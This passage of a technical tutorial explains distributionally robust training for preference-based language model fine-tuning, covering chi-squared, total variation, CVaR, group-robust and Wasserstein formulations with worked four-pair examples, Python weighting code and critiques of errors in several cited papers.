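Xu and colleagues load their Llama models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near a loss of 0.693, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0039 apart. At τ = 0.005, one such step changes a pair's weight by a factor of 2.2, so rounding alone could determine which pairs get the most weight in the batch. The model can run in bfloat16, but the code should sum the token log-probabilities and compute the losses and weights in 32-bit precision.

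## Training against a chi-squared ball with a one-dimensional search

In a chi-squared ball, the worst-case weights are zero for examples with losses below a threshold and increase linearly with the loss above it. The threshold is the only unknown at each step, and a short search finds it, so an implementation can keep the radius fixed throughout training.

### The dual form and the threshold

Because the weights sum to 1, the chi-squared divergence, the average of (n wᵢ − 1)², equals n Σ wᵢ² − 1, so the ball of radius ρ contains exactly the weights with n Σ wᵢ² ≤ 1 + ρ. Write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For any number u and any weights in the ball,

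Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ = u + Σ wᵢ (ℓᵢ − u)

≤ u + Σ wᵢ (ℓᵢ − u)₊

≤ u + √(Σ wᵢ²) × √(Σ (ℓᵢ − u)₊²)

≤ u + √(1 + ρ) × √(mean of (ℓᵢ − u)₊²).

The third line is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Every u therefore gives an upper bound on the robust loss, and the lowest bound is the robust loss itself:

robust loss = min over u of { u + √(1 + ρ) × √(mean of (ℓᵢ − u)₊²) }.

The three inequalities become equalities when the weights are zero below u, proportional to (ℓᵢ − u)₊ above it, and on the edge of the ball. The worst-case weights are therefore

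wᵢ = (ℓᵢ − u)₊ / Σ (ℓⱼ − u)₊,

with u chosen so that their divergence is exactly ρ. Written out, that condition is

mean of (ℓᵢ − u)₊² / (mean of (ℓᵢ − u)₊)² = 1 + ρ.

The left side never falls as u rises, so bisection can find the solution. As with KL, a very large radius is an exception. If k examples tie for the highest loss and ρ is at least n/k − 1, those k examples share all the weight equally. For the four pairs, this happens once ρ reaches 3.

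Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the same dual with the factor √(1 + 2ρ). The two formulas agree because Duchi and Namkoong define chi-squared with a factor of ½, which makes their radius half as large for the same ball.

For the batch of four pairs at ρ = 0.5, the threshold is u = −0.196. The losses exceed it by 0.396, 0.696, 1.096 and 2.596. Dividing each excess by their total, 4.783, gives weights of 0.083, 0.145, 0.229 and 0.543, and the average loss under these weights is 1.598. The dual form gives the same value: the mean of the squared excesses is 2.145, its root is 1.465, and −0.196 + 1.225 × 1.465 = 1.598. When each weight is multiplied by the DPO factor σ(−m), pair 4 supplies 70 per cent of the total gradient weight, up from 44 per cent under plain DPO.

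### The algorithm

Each training step does the following:

1. Compute the DPO losses under the current policy and gather them from all workers.
2. Sort the losses and store running sums of the losses and their squares.
3. Find u by bisection between (mean − √(variance/ρ)) and the highest loss. If the ratio in the condition above exceeds 1 + ρ at the midpoint, lower the upper end to the midpoint; otherwise raise the lower end.
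4. Compute the weights from u.
5. Take a gradient step on Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ with the weights held constant.

The lower end in step 3 is always safe, because replacing negative excesses with zero can only lower the ratio at that point. Sorting makes each check fast for large n, since the running sums supply both means without another pass over the losses. For a batch of a few hundred pairs, it is simpler to skip the sort:

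```python
def chi2_weights(losses, rho):              # requires rho > 0
    l = losses.detach().double()
    n, sd = l.numel(), l.std(unbiased=False)
    if sd < 1e-8:                           # all losses equal
        return torch.full_like(losses, 1 / n)
    lo, hi = l.mean() - sd / rho**0.5, l.max()
    for _ in range(40):
        u = (lo + hi) / 2
        a = (l - u).clamp(min=0)
        if n * (a**2).sum() > (1 + rho) * a.sum()**2:
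            hi = u
        else:
            lo = u
    a = (l - lo).clamp(min=0)
    return (a / a.sum()).to(losses.dtype)

objective = (chi2_weights(losses, rho) * losses).sum()
```

The test for equal losses matters at the first step of DPO, when all the losses are equal and the formula for the weights becomes zero divided by zero. Using plain DPO for the first few steps keeps early updates from following noise in the losses, as it does with a fixed KL radius.

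Duchi and Namkoong use the same scheme on datasets of roughly 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They recompute the weights by bisection at every iteration.

Holding the weights constant during differentiation is as important as it was for KL. If automatic differentiation treats u as a constant but differentiates the rest of the weight formula, the coefficients for the four pairs become −0.21, −0.08, 0.08 and 0.71, and the first two pairs move in the wrong direction. Alternatively, a programmer can differentiate the dual expression with u held constant, because its derivative with respect to ℓᵢ at the optimal u is exactly wᵢ. The dual expression and the weighted loss also have the same value at that u, so either can be plotted as the training curve.

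### The link to variance

When every weight is positive, the threshold has a closed form. Write μ for the mean loss and s for the standard deviation. The condition on u then reduces to u = μ − s/√ρ, which gives

n wᵢ = 1 + √ρ × (ℓᵢ − μ)/s

robust loss = μ + √(ρ × variance).

For the four pairs at ρ = 0.5 this is 1 + √(0.5 × 0.715) = 1.598, as before. Training against a small chi-squared ball is therefore the same as training on the average loss plus a penalty on the spread of the losses. If two policies have the same average loss, the one whose losses vary less across the data has the lower objective.

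The closed form holds as long as the smallest loss is at least μ − s/√ρ. For the four pairs, it holds up to a radius of 0.715/0.64 = 1.117. Kuhn and colleagues prove that μ + √(ρ × variance) is an upper bound on the robust loss at any radius, so beyond this point the formula overstates the worst case.

Most smooth divergences look like chi-squared when the weights are nearly equal, so training against a small ball of almost any kind is close to adding a variance penalty. For KL, the matching chi-squared radius is twice as large. With the four pairs, a KL radius of 0.01 and a chi-squared radius of 0.02 both give a robust loss of 1.12. At a KL radius of 0.1, the chi-squared approximation gives 1.38 and the exact value is 1.40. The choice between KL and chi-squared therefore matters little for small radii, unless a few losses are extreme.

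### When easy pairs reach zero weight

Above a radius of 1.117, pair 1 has no weight, and the variance formula is no longer exact.

| ρ | u | Weights of pairs 1 to 4 | Robust loss | μ + √(ρ × variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | −1.44 | 0.168, 0.199, 0.240, 0.393 | 1.293 | 1.293 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.083, 0.145, 0.229, 0.543 | 1.598 | 1.598 |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 0, 0.041, 0.194, 0.765 | 2.032 | 2.036 |
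| 2 | 0.59 | 0, 0, 0.146, 0.854 | 2.180 | 2.196 |
| 3 | 0.9 or more | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.400 | 2.465 |

If only the k hardest pairs keep some weight, the same kind of formula applies to them, and the robust loss is their mean loss plus √(ρₖ × the variance of their losses), where ρₖ = k(1 + ρ)/n − 1. At ρ = 2 only pairs 3 and 4 keep weight, with mean 1.65, variance 0.5625 and ρₖ = 0.5, which gives 2.180. Pairs 1 and 2 contribute nothing to the gradient at that step. If the loss on one of them rises above the threshold, that pair receives weight again.

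Skipping the search and training on μ + √(ρ × variance) at every radius can harm training, even though the last two columns of the table are close, because the gradients differ more than the values. At ρ = 1.5, the variance formula gives pair 1 a coefficient of −0.040, so gradient descent would raise the loss of a pair that the policy already orders correctly, because doing so reduces the spread.

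*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) makes this distinction in general terms, describing the robust form as a coherent risk measure that penalises only downside risk. Coherence requires that raising a loss never lowers the measured risk, and a plain variance penalty can violate this. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) adds that the robust form is convex in the parameters whenever the loss is, whereas the variance of a convex loss generally isn't convex. A language model's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so for DPO the practical benefit is that no pair gets a negative weight.

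### An error in a published version of the dual

Sahu and Wells use a chi-squared ball in DRO-REBEL, an online method that fits differences in reward by squared error. The dual form is the same whichever loss it averages. In the April 2026 version of the paper, however, Proposition 6.2 and Algorithm 4 use

min over η of { η + √(2ρ) × √(mean of (ℓᵢ − η)₊²) },

where η is the threshold called u above. The paper defines chi-squared without the factor of ½, so the factor in front of the second root should be √(1 + ρ).

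When 2ρ is less than 1, the printed expression has no minimum. For a very negative η, the second root is close to the mean loss μ minus η, so the expression is roughly √(2ρ) × μ + (1 − √(2ρ)) × η, which falls without limit as η falls. For the four pairs at ρ = 0.1, the expression equals −5.1 at η = −10 and −54.8 at η = −100, although no weighted average of these losses can be below 0.2.

The error is in the proof in Appendix H, which switches to the definition with the factor of ½, for which the correct factor would be √(1 + 2ρ). The general dual contains the convex conjugate of the divergence function f, defined as the maximum over t ≥ 0 of st − f(t). Duchi and Namkoong give it as ½[(s + 1)₊² − 1]. Appendix H correctly obtains ½s² + s for s ≥ −1, but gives an infinite value below −1, where the correct value is −½. It then cites a known result to replace the whole expression with ½(s)₊².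 This drops the linear term s, which would have supplied the missing 1 under the root. The appendix also states that the objective grows without limit as η falls, which is true only when 2ρ exceeds 1.

Lemma G.1 in the same paper contradicts the proposition. It correctly gives the robust loss as μ + √(ρ × variance) when no weight reaches zero. At ρ = 0.5, the lemma gives 1.598 for the four pairs, whereas the printed dual approaches the plain mean, 1.0. The paper's slower convergence bound for chi-squared relies on the lemma, so the error in the proposition does not affect it.

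When 2ρ is greater than 1, the printed expression is the exact dual for a ball of radius 2ρ − 1 instead of ρ. Setting ρ to 0.75 therefore trains against a ball of radius 0.5, while setting it to 1 gives the correct radius. Setting it to 2 trains against a ball of radius 3, which with four pairs puts all the weight on pair 4.

When 2ρ is below 1, the printed expression always increases with η, so a search over a finite list of candidates returns the lowest one. In the implementation Sahu and Wells describe, the list contains the distinct loss values and some boundary points. If the lowest candidate is the smallest loss, the four pairs get weights in the proportions 0, 0.094, 0.219 and 0.688 for every ρ below 0.5. The correct weights at ρ = 0.1 are 0.175, 0.203, 0.241 and 0.381, so the training is far more aggressive than intended. If the lowest candidate is a boundary point at −10, the proportions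 range only from 0.232 to 0.282, and the training is close to the non-robust version.

In either case, ρ no longer controls the shape of the weights. With the scaling derived in Appendix H, ρ changes only their total, which is 0.31 at ρ = 0.1 when the lowest candidate is the smallest loss. AdamW, the optimiser in the paper's emotion experiments, largely cancels the effect of scaling the gradient by a constant. Training with several small values of ρ could therefore produce nearly identical models, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the method is insensitive to ρ.

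The paper's training details give no value for ρ, so it is unclear which of these cases applied to the reported runs. A reimplementation should use √(1 + ρ) and search for u over a continuous range. Even with the correct factor, searching only the loss values is too coarse, because u lies below the smallest loss whenever all the weights are positive. At ρ = 0.5, the best choice of u among the four pairs' losses is 0.2. This gives a bound of 1.626, close to the true 1.598, but the resulting weights have a divergence of 1.117, more than twice the chosen radius. One test of an implementation is to pass in the four losses at ρ = 0.5 and check that the weights are 0.083, 0.145, 0.229 and 0.543.

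### Linear and exponential weights compared

On a mild batch, the two divergences give similar weights. The chi-squared weights at ρ = 0.5 have a KL divergence of 0.23 from equal weights. The exponential weights with the same KL divergence, at λ ≈ 1.36, are 0.112, 0.139, 0.187 and 0.563. KL gives slightly more weight to the hardest pair, and to the easiest, since an exponential weight never reaches zero.

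The difference grows when a loss is extreme. If pair 4's loss doubled to 4.8 while u and λ stayed the same, the ratio of its weight to pair 3's would rise from 2.4 to 4.6 under chi-squared and from 3.0 to 17.6 under KL. The DPO loss of a very badly ordered pair is close to −m, so the pair's weight grows linearly with −m under chi-squared but exponentially under KL.

In a real training loop with a fixed radius, u and λ would adjust, and the ball limits how much weight one example can take. For chi-squared, the largest possible weight is (1 + √(ρ(n − 1)))/n, which is 0.29 per cent for a dataset of 60,000 pairs with ρ = 0.5. The small-radius rule matches this ball to a KL ball of radius 0.25, in which one pair can take about 3.7 per cent, or 13 times as much. A single wrong label can therefore do more damage under KL. But chi-squared weighting still gives more weight to wrong labels with high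 losses, and its limit offers little protection in a small batch. With four pairs and ρ = 0.5, one pair can take 56 per cent of the weight.

Duchi and Namkoong place chi-squared and KL in one family of divergences, indexed by k. The worst-case weights are proportional to the excess loss (ℓ − u)₊ raised to the power 1/(k − 1). Chi-squared is the case k = 2, where the weights grow linearly with the excess loss. They grow as its cube root at k = 4 and as its square at k = 1.5. KL is the limit as k approaches 1.

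Steeper weights require stronger conditions on the losses and can require more data. The robust loss over a population is finite for a chi-squared ball if the losses have finite variance, while a KL ball requires the average of exp(ℓ/λ) to be finite for some λ. Duchi and Namkoong also bound the gap between the fitted model's robust loss and the best achievable. Up to a logarithmic factor, the gap shrinks as n^(−1/2) for k of 2 or more, but only as n^(−1/3) at k = 1.5, and they prove that no method can do substantially better in general. Chi-squared (k = 2) therefore has the steepest weights in the family that still achieve the n^(−1/2) rate.

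Sahu and Wells's bounds for DRO-REBEL differ in a similar way. Their slower KL bound contains the same kind of exponential factor as the bound for KLDPO, whereas the chi-squared bound contains only the largest loss and its square divided by the smallest allowed λ. The chi-squared bound also assumes that no example's weight reaches zero, so it doesn't cover the larger radii in the table above.

The flatter weights protect less against large shifts. In a simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 points, a tenth of them with flipped labels, and then rotated the true decision rule to create a shift. With no rotation, ordinary training had the lowest average loss and k = 1.5 the highest, but under large rotations the order reversed. The classifiers were five-dimensional and used a hinge loss, so the result illustrates the trade-off but doesn't establish which divergence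 suits preference data.

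## Training against total variation balls, worst fractions and worst-off groups

The KL and chi-squared weights depend on the size of each loss, whereas the worst-case weights in a total variation ball depend only on the order of the losses, so an implementation can find them by sorting. A closely related method averages the losses over the fraction of the data with the highest losses. The adversary can also reweight known groups of pairs instead of single pairs.

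### Moving mass from the lowest losses to the highest

In a total variation ball of radius ρ whose distributions put weight only on observed examples, the adversary moves a mass of ρ from the examples with the lowest losses to the example with the highest. For the four pairs at ρ = 0.1, pair 1's weight falls from 0.25 to 0.15 and pair 4's rises from 0.25 to 0.35. Pair 1 has a loss of 0.2 and pair 4 has a loss of 2.4, so the robust loss is 1 + 0.1 × (2.4 − 0.2) = 1.22.

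```python
def tv_weights(losses, rho):
    l = losses.detach()
    n = l.numel()
    order = l.argsort()                                # lowest loss first
    rank = torch.arange(n, device=l.device)
    taken = (rho * n - rank).clamp(0, 1) / n
    w = torch.full((n,), 1 / n, device=l.device)
    w[order] -= taken
    w[order[-1]] += taken.sum()
    return w
```

Small changes in the losses leave these weights unchanged unless they change the order, so this method avoids the faulty gradients that can arise from differentiating KL weights. But the weights jump when the order changes, even if the losses are almost equal. If the four losses were 0.692, 0.693, 0.693 and 0.694, pair 4 would still get a weight of 0.35. Training should therefore start with a few steps of plain DPO, as with the other fixed-radius methods.

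The worst pair gets weight ρ + 1/n, so its weight stays above ρ however large the batch is. At ρ = 0.1, one mislabelled pair in a dataset of 60,000 could take 10 per cent of the total weight, compared with at most 0.29 per cent in the chi-squared ball of radius 0.5.

### The mean of the worst fraction

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at fraction α is the mean loss over the worst α of the data. For the worst half of the four pairs, it is (0.9 + 2.4)/2 = 1.65. CVaR is also a robust loss, for the set of all weights that are at most 1/(αn) each. Its dual form is

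CVaR = min over u of { u + (1/α) × mean of (ℓᵢ − u)₊ }.

At α = 0.5 and u = 0.9, this is 0.9 + 2 × 0.375 = 1.65. When αn is a whole number k, the code only needs to average the k largest losses. CVaR gives every pair above the threshold the same weight, and is the limit of Duchi and Namkoong's family of divergences as the family's index goes to infinity.

The total variation worst case combines CVaR with the maximum. After the adversary removes a mass of ρ from the lowest losses, the remaining 1 − ρ covers the worst 1 − ρ of the data, and the removed mass sits on the highest loss:

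robust loss = (1 − ρ) × CVaR at fraction 1 − ρ + ρ × highest loss.

At ρ = 0.1, the two terms are 0.98 and 0.24.

| Ambiguity set | Weights of pairs 1 to 4 | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, ρ = 0.1 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.25, 0.35 | 1.22 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.55 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 2.03 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.75 or more | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.40 |
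| CVaR, worst three quarters | 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.27 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.65 |

CVaR is much less exposed to a single wrong label. If training uses the worst half of 60,000 pairs, no pair can receive more than 0.0033 per cent of the weight. CVaR also protects unidentified groups, because any group that makes up at least α of the data has an average loss no higher than CVaR at α. A total variation ball needs a radius of 0.5 to cover every group that makes up half the data, and that radius raises the robust loss for the four pairs from 1.65 to 2.03.

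### Algorithms for DPO, reward models and policies

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) apply robust training to DPO and to both stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback. All their theorems and main experiments use total variation, defined with the same factor of ½ as here. They use chi-squared only in supplementary experiments on reward models and define it with a factor of ½, so their radius of 0.2 is 0.4 in the convention used here.

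Their DPO algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Sample a minibatch and compute the DPO loss of each pair.
2. Find the worst-case weights for the minibatch.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss, holding the weights constant.

In the convex case, which their theory covers, Mandal and colleagues average the parameters over all steps to get the final model. For other reward models, they keep the best model from training. Their printed DPO objective is missing the minus sign before log σ, which an implementer has to restore. They find the weights with cvxpy, a general-purpose optimisation library, but sorting gives the same result.

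Reward-model fitting follows the same steps with the loss −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* classifies the method as protection against shifts in data or prompts. The DPO and reward-model versions reweight whole pairs, including their labels, while the adversary in policy optimisation changes only the prompts.

To optimise the policy, the algorithm generates one response to each prompt in the minibatch and computes each response's penalised reward, r̂(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), where r̂ is the fitted reward model. The adversary then moves weight from the prompts with the highest penalised rewards to the prompt with the lowest. The policy takes a natural gradient step, which rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy's distribution.

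In the theory, a prompt's value is an average over responses, but the algorithm ranks prompts by a single response each. A prompt can therefore get a high weight because the policy happened to generate one bad answer. In the experiments, Mandal and colleagues replace the natural gradient with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They multiply either the rewards and advantages or the policy loss by the worst-case weights. Weighting the rewards and advantages worked slightly better in early tests.

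### A gap in the convergence guarantees

For linear reward models and log-linear DPO policies, Mandal and colleagues state that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps. Each step uses a minibatch of about 1/ε² pairs, up to logarithmic factors, for a total of about 1/ε⁴ pairs. The argument relies on a lemma that the robust loss of a minibatch of size n is, on average, within about √(log n/n) of the robust loss of the full distribution.

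The proof of this lemma wrongly bounds the root mean square of the worst-case density ratio by its mean. A root mean square is never smaller than the mean, and in a total variation ball the root mean square has no fixed bound, because one rare example can receive a probability mass of ρ.

Suppose one pair in a million has loss B and the rest have loss 0. At ρ = 0.5, the robust loss is about 0.5B. A minibatch of 10,000 contains the bad pair about 1 per cent of the time, so its average robust loss is only about 0.005B. The lemma bounds the gap at 0.22B, but the true gap is about 0.495B, so the stated guarantees do not follow. The algorithm still minimises the average robust loss of a minibatch, which can be a reasonable objective, but that loss can be far below the robust loss of the dataset. The argument works for chi-squared balls, which limit the root mean square directly. The weight cap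 in CVaR also limits it, although minibatch estimates of CVaR are still biased.

Under the guarantee for policy optimisation, training takes on the order of log(1/ε) steps, with minibatches of about 1/ε⁴ prompts. The guarantee assumes that every worst-case weight stays above some positive minimum. In a total variation ball, the prompt with the highest value has a weight of zero once ρ reaches 1/n, barring ties. The theorem therefore applies only to radii below 1/n, and it requires large n, which makes this limit small. For a minibatch of 16, the limit is 0.0625, which is below the smallest radius in the PPO experiments, 0.1.

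### Results for total variation training

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-it and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B-Instruct on Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. They used 400,000 examples for reward models and DPO, and 5,000 for PPO. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The table gives the Gemma results in per cent, with standard errors over five runs.

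| Reward model | RewardBench average | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.3 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 71.4 ± 1.6 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 52.1 ± 7.3 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 44.7 ± 10.9 |

The largest average gain, 0.6 points, is within the noise, and the reasoning gain of 4.6 points at the same radius is just under two standard errors. Accuracy on the harder chat questions fell from 45.0 to 42.5 per cent. The best robust Mistral reward model averaged 78.8 per cent, below the standard model's 79.3.

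The largest gain that Mandal and colleagues highlight, 23.4 points on a set of mathematics questions, comes from a single run at ρ = 0.4. At that radius, the five-run reasoning average falls by 14.7 points. The other reasoning gains they list are also the best across six radii for each subset. Searching over that many noisy results would produce some gains even if the method had no effect.

The PPO results have a similar weakness. At ρ = 0.1, the reasoning score rose from 45.9 to 55.9 per cent in a single run. The mathematics score rose from 14.1 to 38.3, but scores on all six programming subsets fell. The reward model was also robust in this run, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the policy step. On HHH Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 66.9 to 68.1 at the same radius, but it changed little at most other radii.

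Robust DPO has the strongest results. The table shows percentage accuracy on Unified-Feedback, the source of the training data, and on two outside test sets.

| Radius | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

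The gain of 3.3 points on MT-Bench at ρ = 0.4 is large compared with its standard error of 0.9. But accuracy on the training distribution rises by a similar amount and is highest at ρ = 1, where the algorithm trains on only the hardest pair in each minibatch. Part of the improvement may therefore come from concentrating on hard examples, which can help even without a distribution shift. These results don't separate that effect from a gain in robustness.

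Mandal and colleagues also trained reward models without one of the data sources, a set of comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. At ρ = 0.2, total variation training raised HHH Alignment accuracy from 78.2 to 80.6 per cent but lowered MT-Bench accuracy from 75.8 to 74.4. In the corresponding chi-squared experiment, a radius of 0.2 lowered HHH Alignment accuracy by 0.9 points and raised MT-Bench accuracy by 0.8.

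### Alternating updates for known groups

Alternating between updating the weights and updating the policy becomes practical when the adversary controls only a few group weights. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They abbreviate their method as GRPO, which more often stands for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.

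Let N be the number of pairs, N_g the number in group g, and ω_g the group's weight. Each step of the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a pair at random from the dataset, and note its group g and loss ℓ.
2. Multiply ω_g by exp(η × (N/N_g) × ℓ), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum.
4. Take a gradient step on the policy with the pair's gradient multiplied by ω_g × N/N_g.

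The factor N/N_g compensates for small groups coming up less often, so that on average each group contributes its mean loss. Ramesh and colleagues print the DPO loss here as log σ(m), without the minus sign. Used as printed, this loss would lower the weight of the worst group and train the policy towards the rejected responses. Their convergence result requires a non-negative loss, so they clearly intend −log σ(m).

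Suppose that pairs 1 and 2 form group A and pairs 3 and 4 form group B, so N/N_g is 2 for both groups. Both start with a weight of 0.5, and η is 0.1. If the algorithm draws pair 4, it multiplies group B's weight by exp(0.1 × 2 × 2.4) = 1.62. After normalisation, the weights are 0.38 for group A and 0.62 for group B, and the algorithm multiplies pair 4's gradient by 1.24. Drawing pair 1 would raise group A's weight slightly, to 0.51, because every loss is positive.

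A less noisy version uses the mean losses of both groups, 0.35 and 1.65, at every step. The multipliers are then 1.04 and 1.18, and group B's weight rises to 0.53. If the losses stayed the same, its weight would reach 0.99 after 35 steps, and the weighted loss would approach the worst-group loss of 1.65. In real training, group B's loss falls as the policy learns from it. The weights reflect cumulative losses, so a group can keep a high weight for some time after its loss has fallen.

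The step size for the group weights, η, has to match the scale of the loss. In their language-model experiment, Ramesh and colleagues used η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. At their β of 0.01, the IPO loss starts at 2,500 and the DPO loss at 0.693, so the same η would change the group weights about 3,600 times more slowly with DPO.

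Ramesh and colleagues prove that the error of the averaged policy shrinks as T^(−1/2) over T steps if the loss is convex, bounded and Lipschitz. The proof applies when only the last layer of a language model is fine-tuned, but not to full fine-tuning.

### Experiments with groups, and later methods

The main experiment used Gemma-2B and survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response was the most popular answer in the country named in the prompt, and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random. Over five runs, group-robust IPO had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than plain IPO, and its losses varied less between countries. The answers were single letters, so the experiment did not test whether the method improves longer responses.

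When groups disagree about the same responses, it matters whether the prompt identifies the user's group. Suppose 80 per cent of users prefer one response and 20 per cent prefer the other. If the prompt does not identify the group, plain DPO settles at a margin of log 4, with losses of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Group-robust training settles at a margin of zero, where both groups have a loss of 0.69. The minority is better off, but the policy no longer favours either response. If the prompt identifies the group, the policy can learn both preferences, but the developer must then know each user's group at deployment.

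In simulations with two groups, Ramesh and colleagues also tested a simpler baseline that weights each pair by the inverse of its group's size. This baseline did nearly as well as robust training when the groups differed only in size, but did worse when one group was also harder to learn. In some simulations, though, the group-robust version of IPO led to worse responses than plain IPO.

Later work extends the idea to other mixtures of data. Mandal and colleagues describe AutoMixAlign, a 2025 method that adjusts the mix of datasets during DPO training to balance performance across tasks. Jian and Yang's TPO adds Wasserstein sets within the groups, making the problem a tri-level optimisation.

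### When group labels justify their cost

Collecting group labels is most useful when a known minority is small and hard to learn. Without group labels, CVaR would have to train on the hardest 5 per cent of pairs to protect a group that makes up 5 per cent of the data. If 5 per cent of the preference labels are wrong, many of those pairs could be mislabelled. Group labels let the adversary raise the weight of all the minority's pairs together, both easy and hard. CVaR may be sufficient for a group that makes up half the data.

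Group labels are less useful if the groups in the dataset don't match the differences among future users. A model balanced across countries can still serve older users badly in every country. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty. If the groups are unknown but likely to matter, an alternative is to infer them. Xu and colleagues describe a 2024 method that uses expectation-maximisation to learn separate reward functions for subpopulations, then trains a policy for the worst-off subpopulation.

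Small groups make the updates noisy. At η = 0.1 and a loss of 0.693, one draw from a group with 20 per cent of the data multiplies its weight by 1.4 before normalisation. For a group with 1 per cent of the data, the multiplier is about 1,000. The convergence bound of Ramesh and colleagues contains the ratio of N to the size of the smallest group, so if that group shrinks from 20 to 1 per cent of the data, training needs 20 times as many steps to reach the same bound.

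The group averages are uncertain. If losses have a standard deviation of 0.85, as in the four-pair batch, the mean over 25 pairs has a standard error of 0.17. With twenty such groups and no real differences between them, the highest mean would typically be about 0.3 above the true value, and the algorithm would give that group extra weight only because its sample happened to have high losses. A large model can also memorise a small group's pairs, which lowers the group's training loss and weight without helping its users. Merging very small groups and checking group losses on held-out data reduce these problems.

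Ramesh and colleagues also propose limiting the adversary by minimising (1 − c) times the average loss over groups plus c times the worst group's loss. With c = 0.5, the objective for the two groups above is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.65 = 1.325, and neither group's weight can exceed 0.75. They leave the choice of c open.

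## Training against a Wasserstein ball with gradient penalties or perturbed inputs

A Wasserstein ball includes altered versions of the training pairs, so the dual form of the robust training problem contains a search for the worst alteration of each pair. Practical algorithms replace this search with a gradient penalty or approximate it with a few steps of gradient ascent on the model's input vectors.

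### Distance between distributions and between texts

Let d(z, z′) be the distance between two examples. A transport plan describes how to move the probability in P̂ until it matches Q. The order-p Wasserstein distance is

W_p(Q, P̂) = ( min over transport plans of the average of d(z, z′)^p )^(1/p).

Sahu and Wells include the pth root in their definition of the Wasserstein distance. Xu and colleagues omit it from theirs, but their dual form contains ρ^p, which requires the root. For p = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the mean squared movement can be at most 0.01 with the root and 0.1 without it. Jian and Yang use half the squared distance and no root, so their radius of 0.005 is equivalent to a radius of 0.1 under the order-2 definition with the root.

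A Wasserstein ball of higher order penalises long moves more heavily. Moving 1 per cent of the probability by 10 units gives an order-1 distance of 0.1 but an order-2 distance of 1.

The function d, or a power of it, is the ground cost. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the place where a developer encodes which points count as close. For preference data there are three common choices:

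- Token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token. Replacing a word with a near-synonym may be a short move. Inserting a word at the start shifts every later token by one position, so it counts as a large change even if the meaning stays the same.
- Hidden features, such as the model's last internal vector for the prompt. Paraphrases of different lengths can be close, but the distances drift during training unless a frozen model supplies the features.
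- Label flips, with a fixed cost for reversing a preference. An infinite cost forbids flips.

A transport cost can combine these choices. Jian and Yang assign a finite cost to moving prompt embeddings and an infinite cost to any change in the responses.

### The dual form and its inner search

As with the other balls, replace the limit on movement with a price λ, here charged per unit of d^p. For a given transport plan, the adversary's result is

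λρ^p + average over the plan of [ ℓ(z′) − λ d(z′, z)^p ].

The examples no longer share a budget, so the adversary can send each one to its own best destination. By strong duality,

robust loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ^p + (1/n) Σ max over z′ of [ ℓ(z′) − λ d(z′, zᵢ)^p ] }.

The maximum over z′ is the search for a nearby but worse example. For the batch of four pairs, suppose that moving an example by t can lower its margin by exactly t. This is unit margin sensitivity. With p = 2, the search for pair i becomes a search over one number:

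max over t ≥ 0 of [ log(1 + exp(−mᵢ + t)) − λt² ].

At ρ = 1, the optimal multiplier on the transport cost is 0.357, and the four pairs move by 0.33, 0.84, 1.15 and 1.37. Their losses rise from 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.4 to 0.27, 0.92, 1.72 and 3.70. Each pair keeps its weight of ¼, so the robust loss is the average of the new losses, 1.65.

In a language model, the effect of moving an input depends on the direction of the move in a space with thousands of dimensions, and no formula gives the maximum effect.

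### An exact case for log-linear policies

The search has an exact answer for some log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) for a fixed feature vector ψ. If the reference policy has the same form with parameters θ_ref, the margin is

m = β (θ − θ_ref)·v, with v = ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻).

Measure the distance between examples as the Euclidean distance between their vectors v, use order 1 and forbid label flips. If v can move without limit, then

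robust loss = DPO loss + ρβ ‖θ − θ_ref‖.

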